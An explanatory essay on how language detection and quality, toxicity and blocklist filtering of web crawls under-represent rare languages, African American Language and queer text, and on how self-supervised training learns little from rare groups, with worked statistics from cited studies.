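### Small error rates and rare languages

A detector can also have very low error rates and still produce a useless collection. Suppose that one page in 100,000 is in some language, and that a detector finds 99% of those pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of all the others. In a crawl of 2.2 billion pages:

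- 22,000 pages are in the language, and the detector finds 21,780 of them.
- Nearly 2.2 billion pages are not, and the detector flags about 2.2 million of those.

Only about 1% of the flagged pages are in the language. In general, if $\pi$ is the language's true share of pages, $r$ the fraction of its pages that the detector finds and $f$ the fraction of other pages that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged pages that are right is

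$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The detector would need an $f$ of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower than in the example, to be right even half the time. The original detector would be right 98% of the time for a language with 5% of pages. The same tool can therefore work well for German and fail for a language with a few thousand pages.

In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' largest comparison, which pooled several test sets and covered 1,351 languages, GlotLID's average $f$ was 0.006%. At that rate, about 14% of the pages flagged in the example would be flagged correctly. The real figure is probably lower, because many of the test texts were Bible passages like those GlotLID was trained on. A developer can set the detector to flag only pages it scores with high confidence, but this also discards genuine pages, of which a rare language has few.

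### CommonLID

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID to test language detectors on real web text. It contains 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects. The team took pages from two Common Crawl crawls and from MADLAD-400, another web dataset. More than 80 volunteers then highlighted the parts in languages they knew. Uzbek has 43,189 lines, four languages have only one each, and 78 have at least 100.

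The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of a language's text that the tool finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A tool needs both to score well. The averages below weight every language equally. A tool scores zero on languages it doesn't cover, which lowers its average over all 109 languages. The last column gives scores on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences.

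| Tool | CommonLID languages covered | F1, covered languages | F1, all languages | F1 on FLORES+, covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 | 87.8 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 90.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 | 71.5 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 80.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 86.2 |
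| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 | 67.9 |

Every tool does worse on web text than on clean sentences, and GlotLID's score drops by 28 points. CLD2, the tool Common Crawl uses, has the best score on the languages it covers, but it doesn't cover 41 of the 109 languages. The scores for covered languages aren't directly comparable between tools, because a tool that covers few languages is mostly tested on the easier ones.

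The large language models that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tried don't solve the problem. On a sample from all their test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5 on 76 widely supported languages, but 66.6 against 90.6 on African languages. CommonLingua, a newer specialised tool that covers 61 African languages, may do better. The mobile operators' association GSMA, which released it with the French company Pleias, reports an F1 of 79 on CommonLID (GSMA, 2026). On Common Crawl's *CommonLID* leaderboard, CommonLingua scores 60.4 over all the languages, the same as GlotLID, so GSMA's higher score may leave out languages that CommonLingua doesn't cover.

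GlotLID's mistakes can put English or French text into a rare language's collection. It mistook a line of English tags naming Liverpool and Real Madrid for Banjar, a language of Indonesian Borneo. It also mistook an English reference to a boxing website for Scots and a French line about Calvin Klein for Northern Sotho. Names, references and fragments are very common on the web, and they contain few of the letter sequences that identify a language.

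One of the listed mistakes may not be a mistake. The annotators labelled a line about China's repression of Uyghur religious life as Uzbek, while GlotLID labelled it as Uyghur. The text looks like Uyghur in Latin letters, so GlotLID was probably right. Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator, so most labels rest on one person's judgement. When several people labelled the same line, they disagreed only 3.2% of the time, often about whether to call it Arabic or a particular kind of Arabic.

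A more serious limitation is that the team used existing detectors to find pages for the volunteers to check. Choosing pages at random would have been impractical, since a Ligurian speaker could read a great many without finding any Ligurian. But text that all the detectors had missed had little chance of getting into the test, so CommonLID probably overstates how well the detectors find rare languages. Some volunteers ran out of pages because the detectors had found so few in their language.

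### What the errors do to the language table

The published share of a language combines the pages that the detector found with the ones that it wrongly flagged:

$$\text{published share} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f.$$

The pages wrongly labelled as a language cannot outnumber all the pages given that label, so the language's published share limits $f$. Tagalog's share is 0.010%, so CLD2 cannot be wrongly labelling more than about 0.01% of other pages as Tagalog. The 0.1% in the example above would be far too high for CLD2, since most of the languages it recognises would then have much larger shares than they do. For the smallest languages, though, even a very low $f$ could account for every labelled page. Burkert and colleagues list Fijian at 0.0001%, or about 2,200 pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion, and one wrong Fijian label in every million pages would produce that many.

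Pages that CLD2 misses lower a language's share. Burkert and colleagues warn that the table probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. But for Tamil to have a ratio of 1, CLD2 would have to be missing about 95% of Tamil pages, which is hard to believe for a language with such a distinctive script. For Tagalog, it would have to be missing 99%. It could easily count pages that mix Tagalog with English as English, but probably not that many. Detection errors might double or halve some of the ratios for large languages without changing which ones are badly under-represented.

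Data Science for Social Impact argues that much of the missing African-language text is already in the archive under the wrong label, such as a Hausa page labelled as Arabic. CommonLID supports the claim that such mislabelling happens, but it can't show how much text is affected, because its makers could only sample pages that some detector had found. To bring the African share to even 1%, mislabelled African-language pages would have to outnumber correctly labelled ones by about 17 to 1. That seems unlikely if the 28 recognised languages include most of the widely written ones. The table gives no indication either way for the other languages.

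The lab also found it hard to confirm which pages were really in African languages. It required AfroLID and GlotLID to agree on each page's language, and kept 109,062 of the 892,000 pages it had shortlisted from a late-2025 crawl, about one in eight. Many of the rejected pages were presumably in other languages. But AfroLID scored only 43.5 on CommonLID even for languages it covers, so the two tools must also have disagreed about a fair amount of text that was in African languages.

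## What filtering removes and whose text it is

After sorting the crawl by language, developers discard most of it. Google built C4 from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and kept 365 million of its 1.1 billion English pages, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Some filtering rules remove only junk, such as placeholder text. Others depend on a page's vocabulary or style and remove some groups' writing much more often than others'.

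Some filters remove far more minority-group text than others. The best-studied case is African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. C4's list of banned words cut AAL's already tiny share of the corpus by about a third. A later filter for educational value seems to have cut it by a factor of about 30.

### How the filters work

The simplest filters count words, sentences or symbols. For C4, Google dropped lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark, and then pages with fewer than five sentences. The rules for Gopher, a DeepMind language model, also limit repetition and symbols, and check for very common words such as "the" and "with".

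A blocklist is a list of banned words. The software discards any page that contains one, regardless of context, so a single use of "sex" is enough to remove a long medical article. C4's list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

A toxicity classifier scores text for hateful, abusive or obscene content. People first label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, and the classifier learns which words and phrases go with each label. It then scores new text, and developers remove whatever scores above a cutoff. The Allen Institute for AI used such a classifier to filter its open corpus, Dolma. A rude word in a calm article doesn't necessarily lead to removal, because the other words also affect the score. But the classifier also learns its labellers' mistakes. If they marked friendly uses of a reclaimed slur as toxic, it will mark them as toxic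 too.

A quality classifier scores pages by their resemblance to text that developers have chosen as good. For GPT-3, the good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the bad examples were ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier gives each word $i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes the probability $q$ that a page belongs with the good examples:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

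where $x_i$ measures how often the word occurs on the page and $b$ is a constant. Words that are more common in the good examples get positive weights, and words that are more common in the crawl get negative ones. Suppose that a word is four times as common in the crawl as in the good examples. If the weights reflected these ratios exactly, five such words would divide a page's odds of being good by $4^5$, or 1,024. Nobody has to write a rule against a dialect for this to lower its scores. The dialect's words only have to be rarer in Wikipedia and published books than on the web.

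OpenAI sampled pages according to these scores, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of being included. The makers of RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, dropped every page that scored below 0.25.

Another way to measure resemblance is to train a small next-word model on Wikipedia and test how well it predicts each web page. If it gives the $n$ words of a page the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the page's perplexity is

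$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i\right).$$

If a language model trained only on an encyclopaedia assigns every word on a page a probability of 1 in 100, the page has a perplexity of 100. Developers keep the pages with low perplexity, which are the ones the model predicts best.

Educational-value filters rely on a language model's ratings instead of chosen examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a large Llama model from Meta rated a sample of pages for educational content. A much smaller classifier, trained to predict those ratings, needed little enough compute to score the whole corpus. Casual conversation gets low scores in any dialect.

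Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages as well as filter them. The model is instructed, for example, to restate a page in clear encyclopaedic prose, and the new version goes into the training set. This can preserve facts from badly written pages that a quality classifier would reject. But rewriting a page in AAL this way would probably remove the dialect while keeping the content. The number of pages about Black Americans could then stay the same while the amount of text in AAL fell. This is a prediction from how rewriting works, and measuring the effect would require comparing the dialects in a corpus before and after rewriting.

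### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues released C4 with and without the blocklist, so the pages it removed can be examined. The blocklist removed 30 million pages, which made up 7.6% of the pages that had passed all the other rules and held 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

Long pages are more likely to be removed because one banned word is enough to exclude a page. If each word independently has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words is kept with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in 5,000, a 400-word page is kept 92% of the time and a 5,000-word page 37% of the time. A blocklist therefore removes long articles, stories and discussion threads more often than short pages, even when their language is no more offensive.

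To find out what the removed pages were about, Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of them at random and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Not all of the remaining 69% were removed by mistake, since some clusters consisted of hate speech and any cluster can contain both harmful and harmless pages. But the list clearly removed a lot of harmless writing along with the pornography.

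They also estimated whose English the list removed, using a dialect model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each page a probability for each of four kinds of English, and they assigned the page to the most likely one.

| Kind of English | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
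|---|---|---|
| AAL | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in African American Language as one in White-aligned English, probably in part because it contains slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed. Whether such a word is friendly or hateful depends on the speaker, which a word list does not take into account. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

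### A shortage that mostly came earlier

C4 would contain little AAL even without the blocklist behind the 42% figure. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect model on a dozen training corpora, including C4 with and without the blocklist. They counted 447,032 AAL pages without the blocklist (0.11% of all pages) and 280,604 with it (0.07%).

Nobody knows what AAL's share would be if its speakers published as much as other people and wrote online as they speak. Many African Americans do not speak it, and those who do often write in mainstream English. Even if the share would be only 1%, everything that happened before the blocklist would have cut it about ninefold, and the blocklist would have cut what was left by about a third. If the share would be higher than 1%, the blocklist would account for even less of the shortage.

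Some filtering happens before the blocklist, however. Pages in the 0.11% version had already passed C4's rules on punctuation and length and its requirement of 99% certainty that the text was English. Any of these could have removed AAL. The best check is RedPajama-v2, a very large collection of Common Crawl text with relatively little filtering. Deas and colleagues put its AAL share at 0.18%, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points, but the number of AAL pages they list for their sample would make it 0.39%. Both figures are low, so most of the shortage in C4 probably comes from who writes online, how they write there and what the crawler fetches.

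C4 also contains little text from several countries with tens of millions of English speakers each. Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 of its pages and found 51.3% in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria. Many sites rent servers abroad, so the true shares are presumably higher, but foreign hosting would have to be extremely common to account for gaps this large.

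The comparison between the two versions of C4 says little about newer filters, some of which have much larger effects. These are the AAL shares that Deas and colleagues report for some of the corpora:

| Corpus | Pages classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
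| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu's AAL share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. The dialect model found 15,907 AAL documents among 1.8 billion. AAL was already scarce after the earlier steps, and the filter removed nearly all of what remained.

An educational filter is partly meant to remove chat, fiction and personal writing, and it removes most of this writing in mainstream English too. The drop in African American Language (AAL) from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu therefore doesn't separate an effect of dialect from an effect of genre. Either way, people training a model on the filtered corpus get almost no AAL.

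### How far to trust the dialect counts

The dialect model behind all these figures is often wrong. Deas and colleagues asked three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics to check 1,054 of the texts it had picked out from C4. The speakers found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts that the model had given a probability of AAL between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it had given a probability above 0.9.

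The detector for African American Language (AAL) became less reliable as its confidence rose. Many of the texts it mislabelled as AAL were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Such names appear often in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, which would explain why a model trained on tweets gives them so much weight and scores pages containing only names highest. The model also mistook Hawaiian Creole for AAL.

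Weighting the annotators' results by the number of C4 pages in each probability band gives an overall confirmation rate of about 42%. If that rate held for every page the model labelled AAL, AAL would make up about 0.03% of C4. The rate may not hold, because almost four-fifths of those pages had probabilities below 0.5, a range the annotators did not check. The model must also miss some AAL, particularly on pages that mix it with mainstream English, and nobody has measured how much.

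The labelling errors matter less for the blocklist comparison, because they would exaggerate the difference between dialects only if the list removed wrongly labelled pages more often than real AAL. But the annotators found AAL features in a larger proportion of the removed texts than of the kept ones, so the true removal rate for AAL is probably no lower than the measured one.

### Whose writing scores as high quality

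Deas and colleagues also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages in AAL and in White Mainstream English, the variety taught in American schools. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL.

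This result is weaker than it looks. Pages counted as AAL if the dialect model gave them a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the pages in that range as AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of its "AAL" pages were keyword lists, which a good filter should reject. The mainstream pages were also about 50% longer on average, and most quality classifiers give longer pages higher scores. The removal rate also depends on where developers set the cutoff, so it cannot be inferred from average scores alone.

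A second test compared three other sources of AAL: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics, and tweets that the same dialect model had classed as AAL. Only the transcripts and lyrics were independent of that model. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations above the other two sources. This suggests that the filters penalize slang, nonstandard spelling and profanity more than AAL grammar itself, but the test included no mainstream English for comparison. Transcripts of everyday AAL conversation are also rare online, so keeping them does little to increase the amount of AAL in a web corpus.

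*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses what website creators say about themselves. It started with 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl that had an "about" page, and extracted each site's topic, its location and, for individuals, the roles they claimed, such as "teacher" or "mother". It then ran ten filters, six measuring quality and four detecting English, on one other page from each site.

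Researchers simulated two policies for filters that score pages: keeping only the top 10% of pages, and removing only the bottom 10%. A neutral filter would keep about 10% of each group's pages under the first policy and remove about 10% under the second. A classifier like GPT-3's kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites under the first policy and removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites under the second. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users link to kept 43% of game developers' pages. One trained on Wikipedia alone kept 33% of sopranos' pages and removed about 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "momma".

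These differences closely match what the reference text covers. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians and few about home inspection. Lucy and colleagues conclude that quality classifiers work partly as topic filters, and in a regression that included topic, region and page length, topic usually had the largest effects. All five model-based quality filters also gave higher scores to more prestigious occupations, although the relationship was small.

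Nearly every filter scored individuals' pages above organisations', even among sites on the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations' polished language would score higher. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Businesses tend to publish short, repetitive pages full of product names. The rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites, compared with 19% from legal sites, probably because fashion sites rely on pictures. A country's wealth, unexpectedly, did not predict its scores, though pages from Asia did badly on several filters, mostly the English detectors.

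Lucy and colleagues did not try to identify authors' race or gender, which people rarely state on "about" pages, so their findings bear on minority groups only indirectly, through people's work and where they live. The study also covered only sites with an "about" page in English, which leaves out people who write on platforms.

The most direct evidence about social class comes from a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, which used articles from American high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a wealthier, more educated or more urban area. School newspapers make a good test because students of similar age write them for the same purpose, which removes much of the difference in genre that complicates comparisons between websites. Students in richer areas may still cover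 different subjects or have more help with editing, so the scores may not reflect dialect alone. Whatever the cause, the filter removes the low-scoring text from the corpus.

### Mentions of gay and transgender people

Filters also remove text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "white", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal by the blocklist. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

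$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{mentioned and removed})}{P(\text{mentioned})\,P(\text{removed})}.$$

The score is zero if pages that mention the term are removed as often as the average page, and $\log 2$ if they are removed twice as often. Terms for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity.

Many of these pages were pornography. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removals were correct by the list's own standard, but the mistaken ones included the kind of ordinary discussion that would balance the pornography elsewhere in the crawl.

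*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared the same blocklist with three other filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The other filters were a list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. None of the other three filters flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and the slur list flagged them less often.

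These percentages are far higher than any real removal rate, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. This also makes the groups hard to compare. In the invented example below, the blocklist flags 1% of the sentences about each group.

| | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
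| Flagged by the blocklist | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged only by another filter | 10 | 3 |
| Blocklist's share of flagged sentences | 50% | 77% |

The last row looks much like the published result, but the whole difference comes from the other filters. In the published figures, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77%. The rates for any group would add up to at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged at least once, so either the calculation must have included some unflagged sentences or the cutoffs must have changed between steps.

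There is still some evidence that the pattern is real. Three guardrail models, which screen chatbot inputs and outputs, also flagged transgender mentions more often, and they were not used to choose the sentences. The rates alone cannot show whether this is because more of the web's sentences about transgender people come from pornography, because the models react to the identity terms themselves, or both.

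To test whether the filters were right, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove them. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for being ones on which the automatic systems disagreed. The panel was also very small, and the two students disagreed on 15% of the sentences. Still, the examples show that the filters make mistakes in both directions. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and all four filters passed an advertisement for sexual webcam shows.

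Slang provides a cleaner test of toxicity classifiers, because researchers can start with sentences that people have already judged harmless. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 such sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, covering more than 500 queer slang terms. Dolma's classifier scored 7.81% of them as toxic, and a version of HateBERT scored 31.16%. The HateBERT version that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 1% of sentences about any group, so classifiers with the same name can differ greatly in strictness. Sentences with reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but drag slang such as "throw shade" and "drag family", which has its roots in Black and Latino communities, could score just as high.

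If the 7.81% figure held for web pages, Dolma's toxicity filter would leave most queer slang in place. Veloso and colleagues also found that small models trained on data mixes with Common Crawl text generally predicted the slang better than models trained on mixes with FineWeb. FineWeb is heavily filtered Common Crawl text, so quality filters may remove more of this slang than toxicity filters do. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mixes also differ in other ways.

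### How the surviving text depicts people

A blocklist can improve a group's portrayal while reducing its share of the data. Deas and colleagues' annotators rated texts in African American Language (AAL) for whether a language model should ever produce them and whether they reinforced stereotypes. The texts the blocklist removed did worse on both measures than those it kept. But the annotators still judged 28.9% of the AAL remaining in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Some of this text got past the list because the writers had disguised banned words with asterisks or odd spellings.

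Those two percentages need care, because the annotators rarely agreed on them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The annotators reached 0.75 on whether a text contained AAL, 0.19 on whether it was appropriate and −0.02 on whether it was a stereotype. The last figure means that knowing one annotator's answer gave no help in predicting another's. The 24.5% is an average of three personal opinions, and a different three people could easily have produced a different number.

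The annotators agreed much better on whether an AAL speaker had written the text (kappa = 0.62). They thought this unlikely for 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features. Most of those texts did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies' social media accounts or from forum users putting on an exaggerated version of the dialect. Another 12% or so of the pages classified as AAL in C4 shared strings of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. One of the lyrics that Deas and colleagues print appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or write to a landlord.

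The blocklist also changed the mix of AAL features in the remaining text. Before filtering, the most common grammatical feature was a missing "is" or "are", as in "he running", but this was far less common afterwards. Speakers from different regions and classes use such features to different degrees, so the list may have removed more of some AAL speakers' writing than of others'.

Even groups that are clearly present in the data can be portrayed unequally. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model that Google had pretrained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0%. They then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned each group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish"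 and 65.7% for "Arab".

The 7.5-point gap in the text matches the direction of the model's bias, but Dodge and colleagues did not show that one caused the other. The size of the gap also depends on the word list and the source of the text. Two other word lists gave gaps of 1.4 and 2.0 points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4 paragraphs from the *New York Times*. There was no gap in those from Al Jazeera, but only because both groups appeared alongside mostly negative words, as one might expect from a news site that reports heavily on war in the Middle East.

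## How self-supervised training learns from rare groups

Each text or image left after crawling, labelling and filtering slightly adjusts the model's parameters during training. In this weak sense, the second premise of the inclusion claim is true: a self-supervised model learns from everything in its data. But it may still learn very little about a group that supplies few of the examples. How much it learns depends on the group's share of the data, the number of its examples, the size of the model, and how much the group's material has in common with everyone else's.

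### A small share of the loss

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. If group $g$ supplies a share $\alpha_g$ of them and the model's average loss on that group is $L_g$, the total is

$$L = \sum_g \alpha_g L_g.$$

Suppose a group supplies 0.1% of a language model's training text. The model's loss is 5 on the group's text and 3 on everyone else's, so it typically gives the right next word a probability of about 0.7% for the group and 5% for the others. The total loss is 3.002. If the model learned to predict the group's text as well as the rest, the total would fall to 3.000. Lowering everyone else's loss from 3 to 2.998, a change nobody would notice in use, would reduce the total by the same amount.

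A model with unlimited capacity and training time could learn both common and rare patterns. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, and using them for one pattern leaves them less available for others. Suppose a model has room for one more pattern, and can learn either one that lowers the majority's loss by 0.01 or one that lowers the loss of a group making up 0.1% of the data by 2. Weighted by each group's share of the data, the first reduces the total loss by about 0.01 and the second by 0.002. Training therefore favours the first, although the second would help the rare group 200 times as much as the first would help the majority. Each training step is based on the same weighted sum, so the model also tends to learn widespread patterns first.

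### A threshold for rare facts

This competition for capacity can stop a model from learning rare facts at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the researchers tested whether the trained models could complete sentences about these people. When 320,000 biographies made up 25% or less of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from them. Above 30%, its recall improved quickly. Longer training barely helped. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

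They explain the threshold by comparing two uses of the same capacity. Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the total loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, $f$. Using that capacity on general web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a bigger model has already learned the most useful patterns. The model stores the fact only if the first reduction is larger. If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

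$$f_{\min} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times larger would learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The 20% share in this experiment is far larger than most minority groups have in web data, but it was spread over 320,000 unrelated people, so each biography made up less than a millionth of the training text. The threshold applies to each fact separately. A grammatical feature of African American Language can recur throughout a group's text, which can put it well above the threshold even if the group supplies only 0.1% of the data. The name of a local councillor may be far below it. Some models are therefore likely to write a small group's language fairly well while knowing little about its people and places.

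A test with real Wikipedia biographies supports this account. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies but kept the same total share of biographies in the training data, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and the model learned four times as many facts.

### How SwAV groups images

Some image methods create another problem because they require the training examples to fall into groups of equal size. Meta's SEER, the image model at the centre of the inclusion claim, used one of these methods, SwAV, which Caron, Misra and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020). The network compares two crops of each photograph with a set of learned reference patterns, called prototypes, and learns to predict each crop's code from the other crop. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the codes for a whole batch of images at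 a time. It divides each crop between the prototypes according to how closely they match, but every prototype must receive the same total over the batch.

If $q^{(k)}$ is the part of one crop's code that belongs to prototype $k$, and $p^{(k)}$ is the network's prediction from the other crop, the loss is

$$-\sum_k q^{(k)} \log p^{(k)}.$$

The method adds up this loss in both directions. Without the equal split, the network could make perfect predictions by giving every image the same code, but that code would be useless for telling images apart.

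The equal split has a side effect when one kind of image is much more common than another. For example, a batch might contain four wedding photographs, three with white dresses and one with a red dress, and the model might have two prototypes. Prototype A resembles the white-dress photographs, and prototype B resembles the red-dress one.

| | Each white-dress photograph (A / B) | Red-dress photograph (A / B) |
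|---|---|---|
| Similarity weights | 8 / 1 | 1 / 8 |
| Code without the equal split | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.89 |
| Code with the equal split | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.03 / 0.97 |

The Sinkhorn algorithm turns the first row into the last by scaling each prototype's weights so that both prototypes have the same total, then scaling each photograph's weights so that they add up to one, and repeating. SwAV does this three times, which gets close to the final values here. Prototype A would have received about 2.8 photographs' worth of weight without the rule but receives 2 with it, so a third of each white-dress photograph's weight now goes to prototype B. The network can satisfy the rule more easily by sorting on another feature that divides the batch in half, such as whether the wedding is indoors. Training then puts less pressure on the network to record the colour of the dress.

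The conflict is milder with thousands of prototypes, because a common kind of image can fill many of them. SEER has 16,000, so a group with 0.1% of the images could fill 16 prototypes by itself. A group with fewer than one image in 16,000 would have to share a prototype with images that look different.

### When the images are not evenly spread

*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) showed that several popular methods have the same bias toward equal-sized groups. It proved that SwAV is a version of k-means that strictly enforces equal cluster sizes. K-means is an old clustering procedure that works best when clusters are about the same size. SimCLR, VICReg and MSN also have this bias, though not as an explicit rule.

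To measure its effect, they trained models on ImageNet with two ways of filling each batch. Balanced batches contained images from 960 of the 1,000 categories, while unbalanced batches contained images from only eight categories for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN. Every image was equally likely to appear under both schemes, so the only difference was which images appeared together. With unbalanced batches, ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and 17.7 points for VICReg and MSN. Data2vec and MAE, which don't have the preference, lost 0.8 and 0.1 points.

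The networks trained on unbalanced batches still estimated distances in a scene about as well as before. They had apparently learned more about shape, pose and texture and less about what the objects were. In a smaller experiment, the researchers pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and made some digits more common than others. A network discarded information about the digits when its training favored groups of equal size, but kept it when its training assumed unequal groups.

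Two categories per batch is an extreme condition that random draws from a billion Instagram images would never produce. The researchers also did not train SwAV, and their result for it is only a proof. Their test on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs in which some species are much more common than others, is closer to real data. When they replaced MSN's preference for equal groups with the true species distribution, accuracy at identifying species rose from 29.1% to 32.1%. A generic assumption of unequal groups, which needs no labels, raised it to 30.1%. On the balanced ImageNet collection, where that assumption is wrong, it reduced species accuracy from 41.9% to 22.0%.

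According to the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), Meta's later model DINOv2 also uses Sinkhorn balancing, but on images that an automatic system selected for their resemblance to curated datasets. DINOv2's good results therefore don't show that the method works on uncurated data.

### Robustness compared with supervised training

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, reached a more encouraging conclusion by comparing self-supervised with supervised training. They made balanced and unbalanced versions of two labelled image collections. In the unbalanced versions of ImageNet, the commonest category had 250 or 400 times as many images as the rarest. In those of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it had 10 or 100 times as many. They trained networks with and without labels on each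 version and then measured the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{unbalanced}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}},$$

always comparing sets with the same number of images. The drop was smaller without labels in every configuration. This held both on the original categories and on new tasks, such as identifying birds, cars, pets and aircraft.

Their explanation is that training with labels lets a network ignore features that don't help it predict those labels. Suppose a collection contains many churches and schools and a few granaries. Thatched roofs distinguish the granaries, though some churches and schools have them too. A supervised network can ignore roofing because it doesn't help to tell a church from a school, and there are too few granaries for the network to learn about thatch from them. A self-supervised network trained to match crops of the same photograph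 can use roofing in every picture, so it can learn about thatch from the common buildings and later use it to recognise granaries. The researchers proved that this happens in a simplified mathematical model with two common categories and one rare one.

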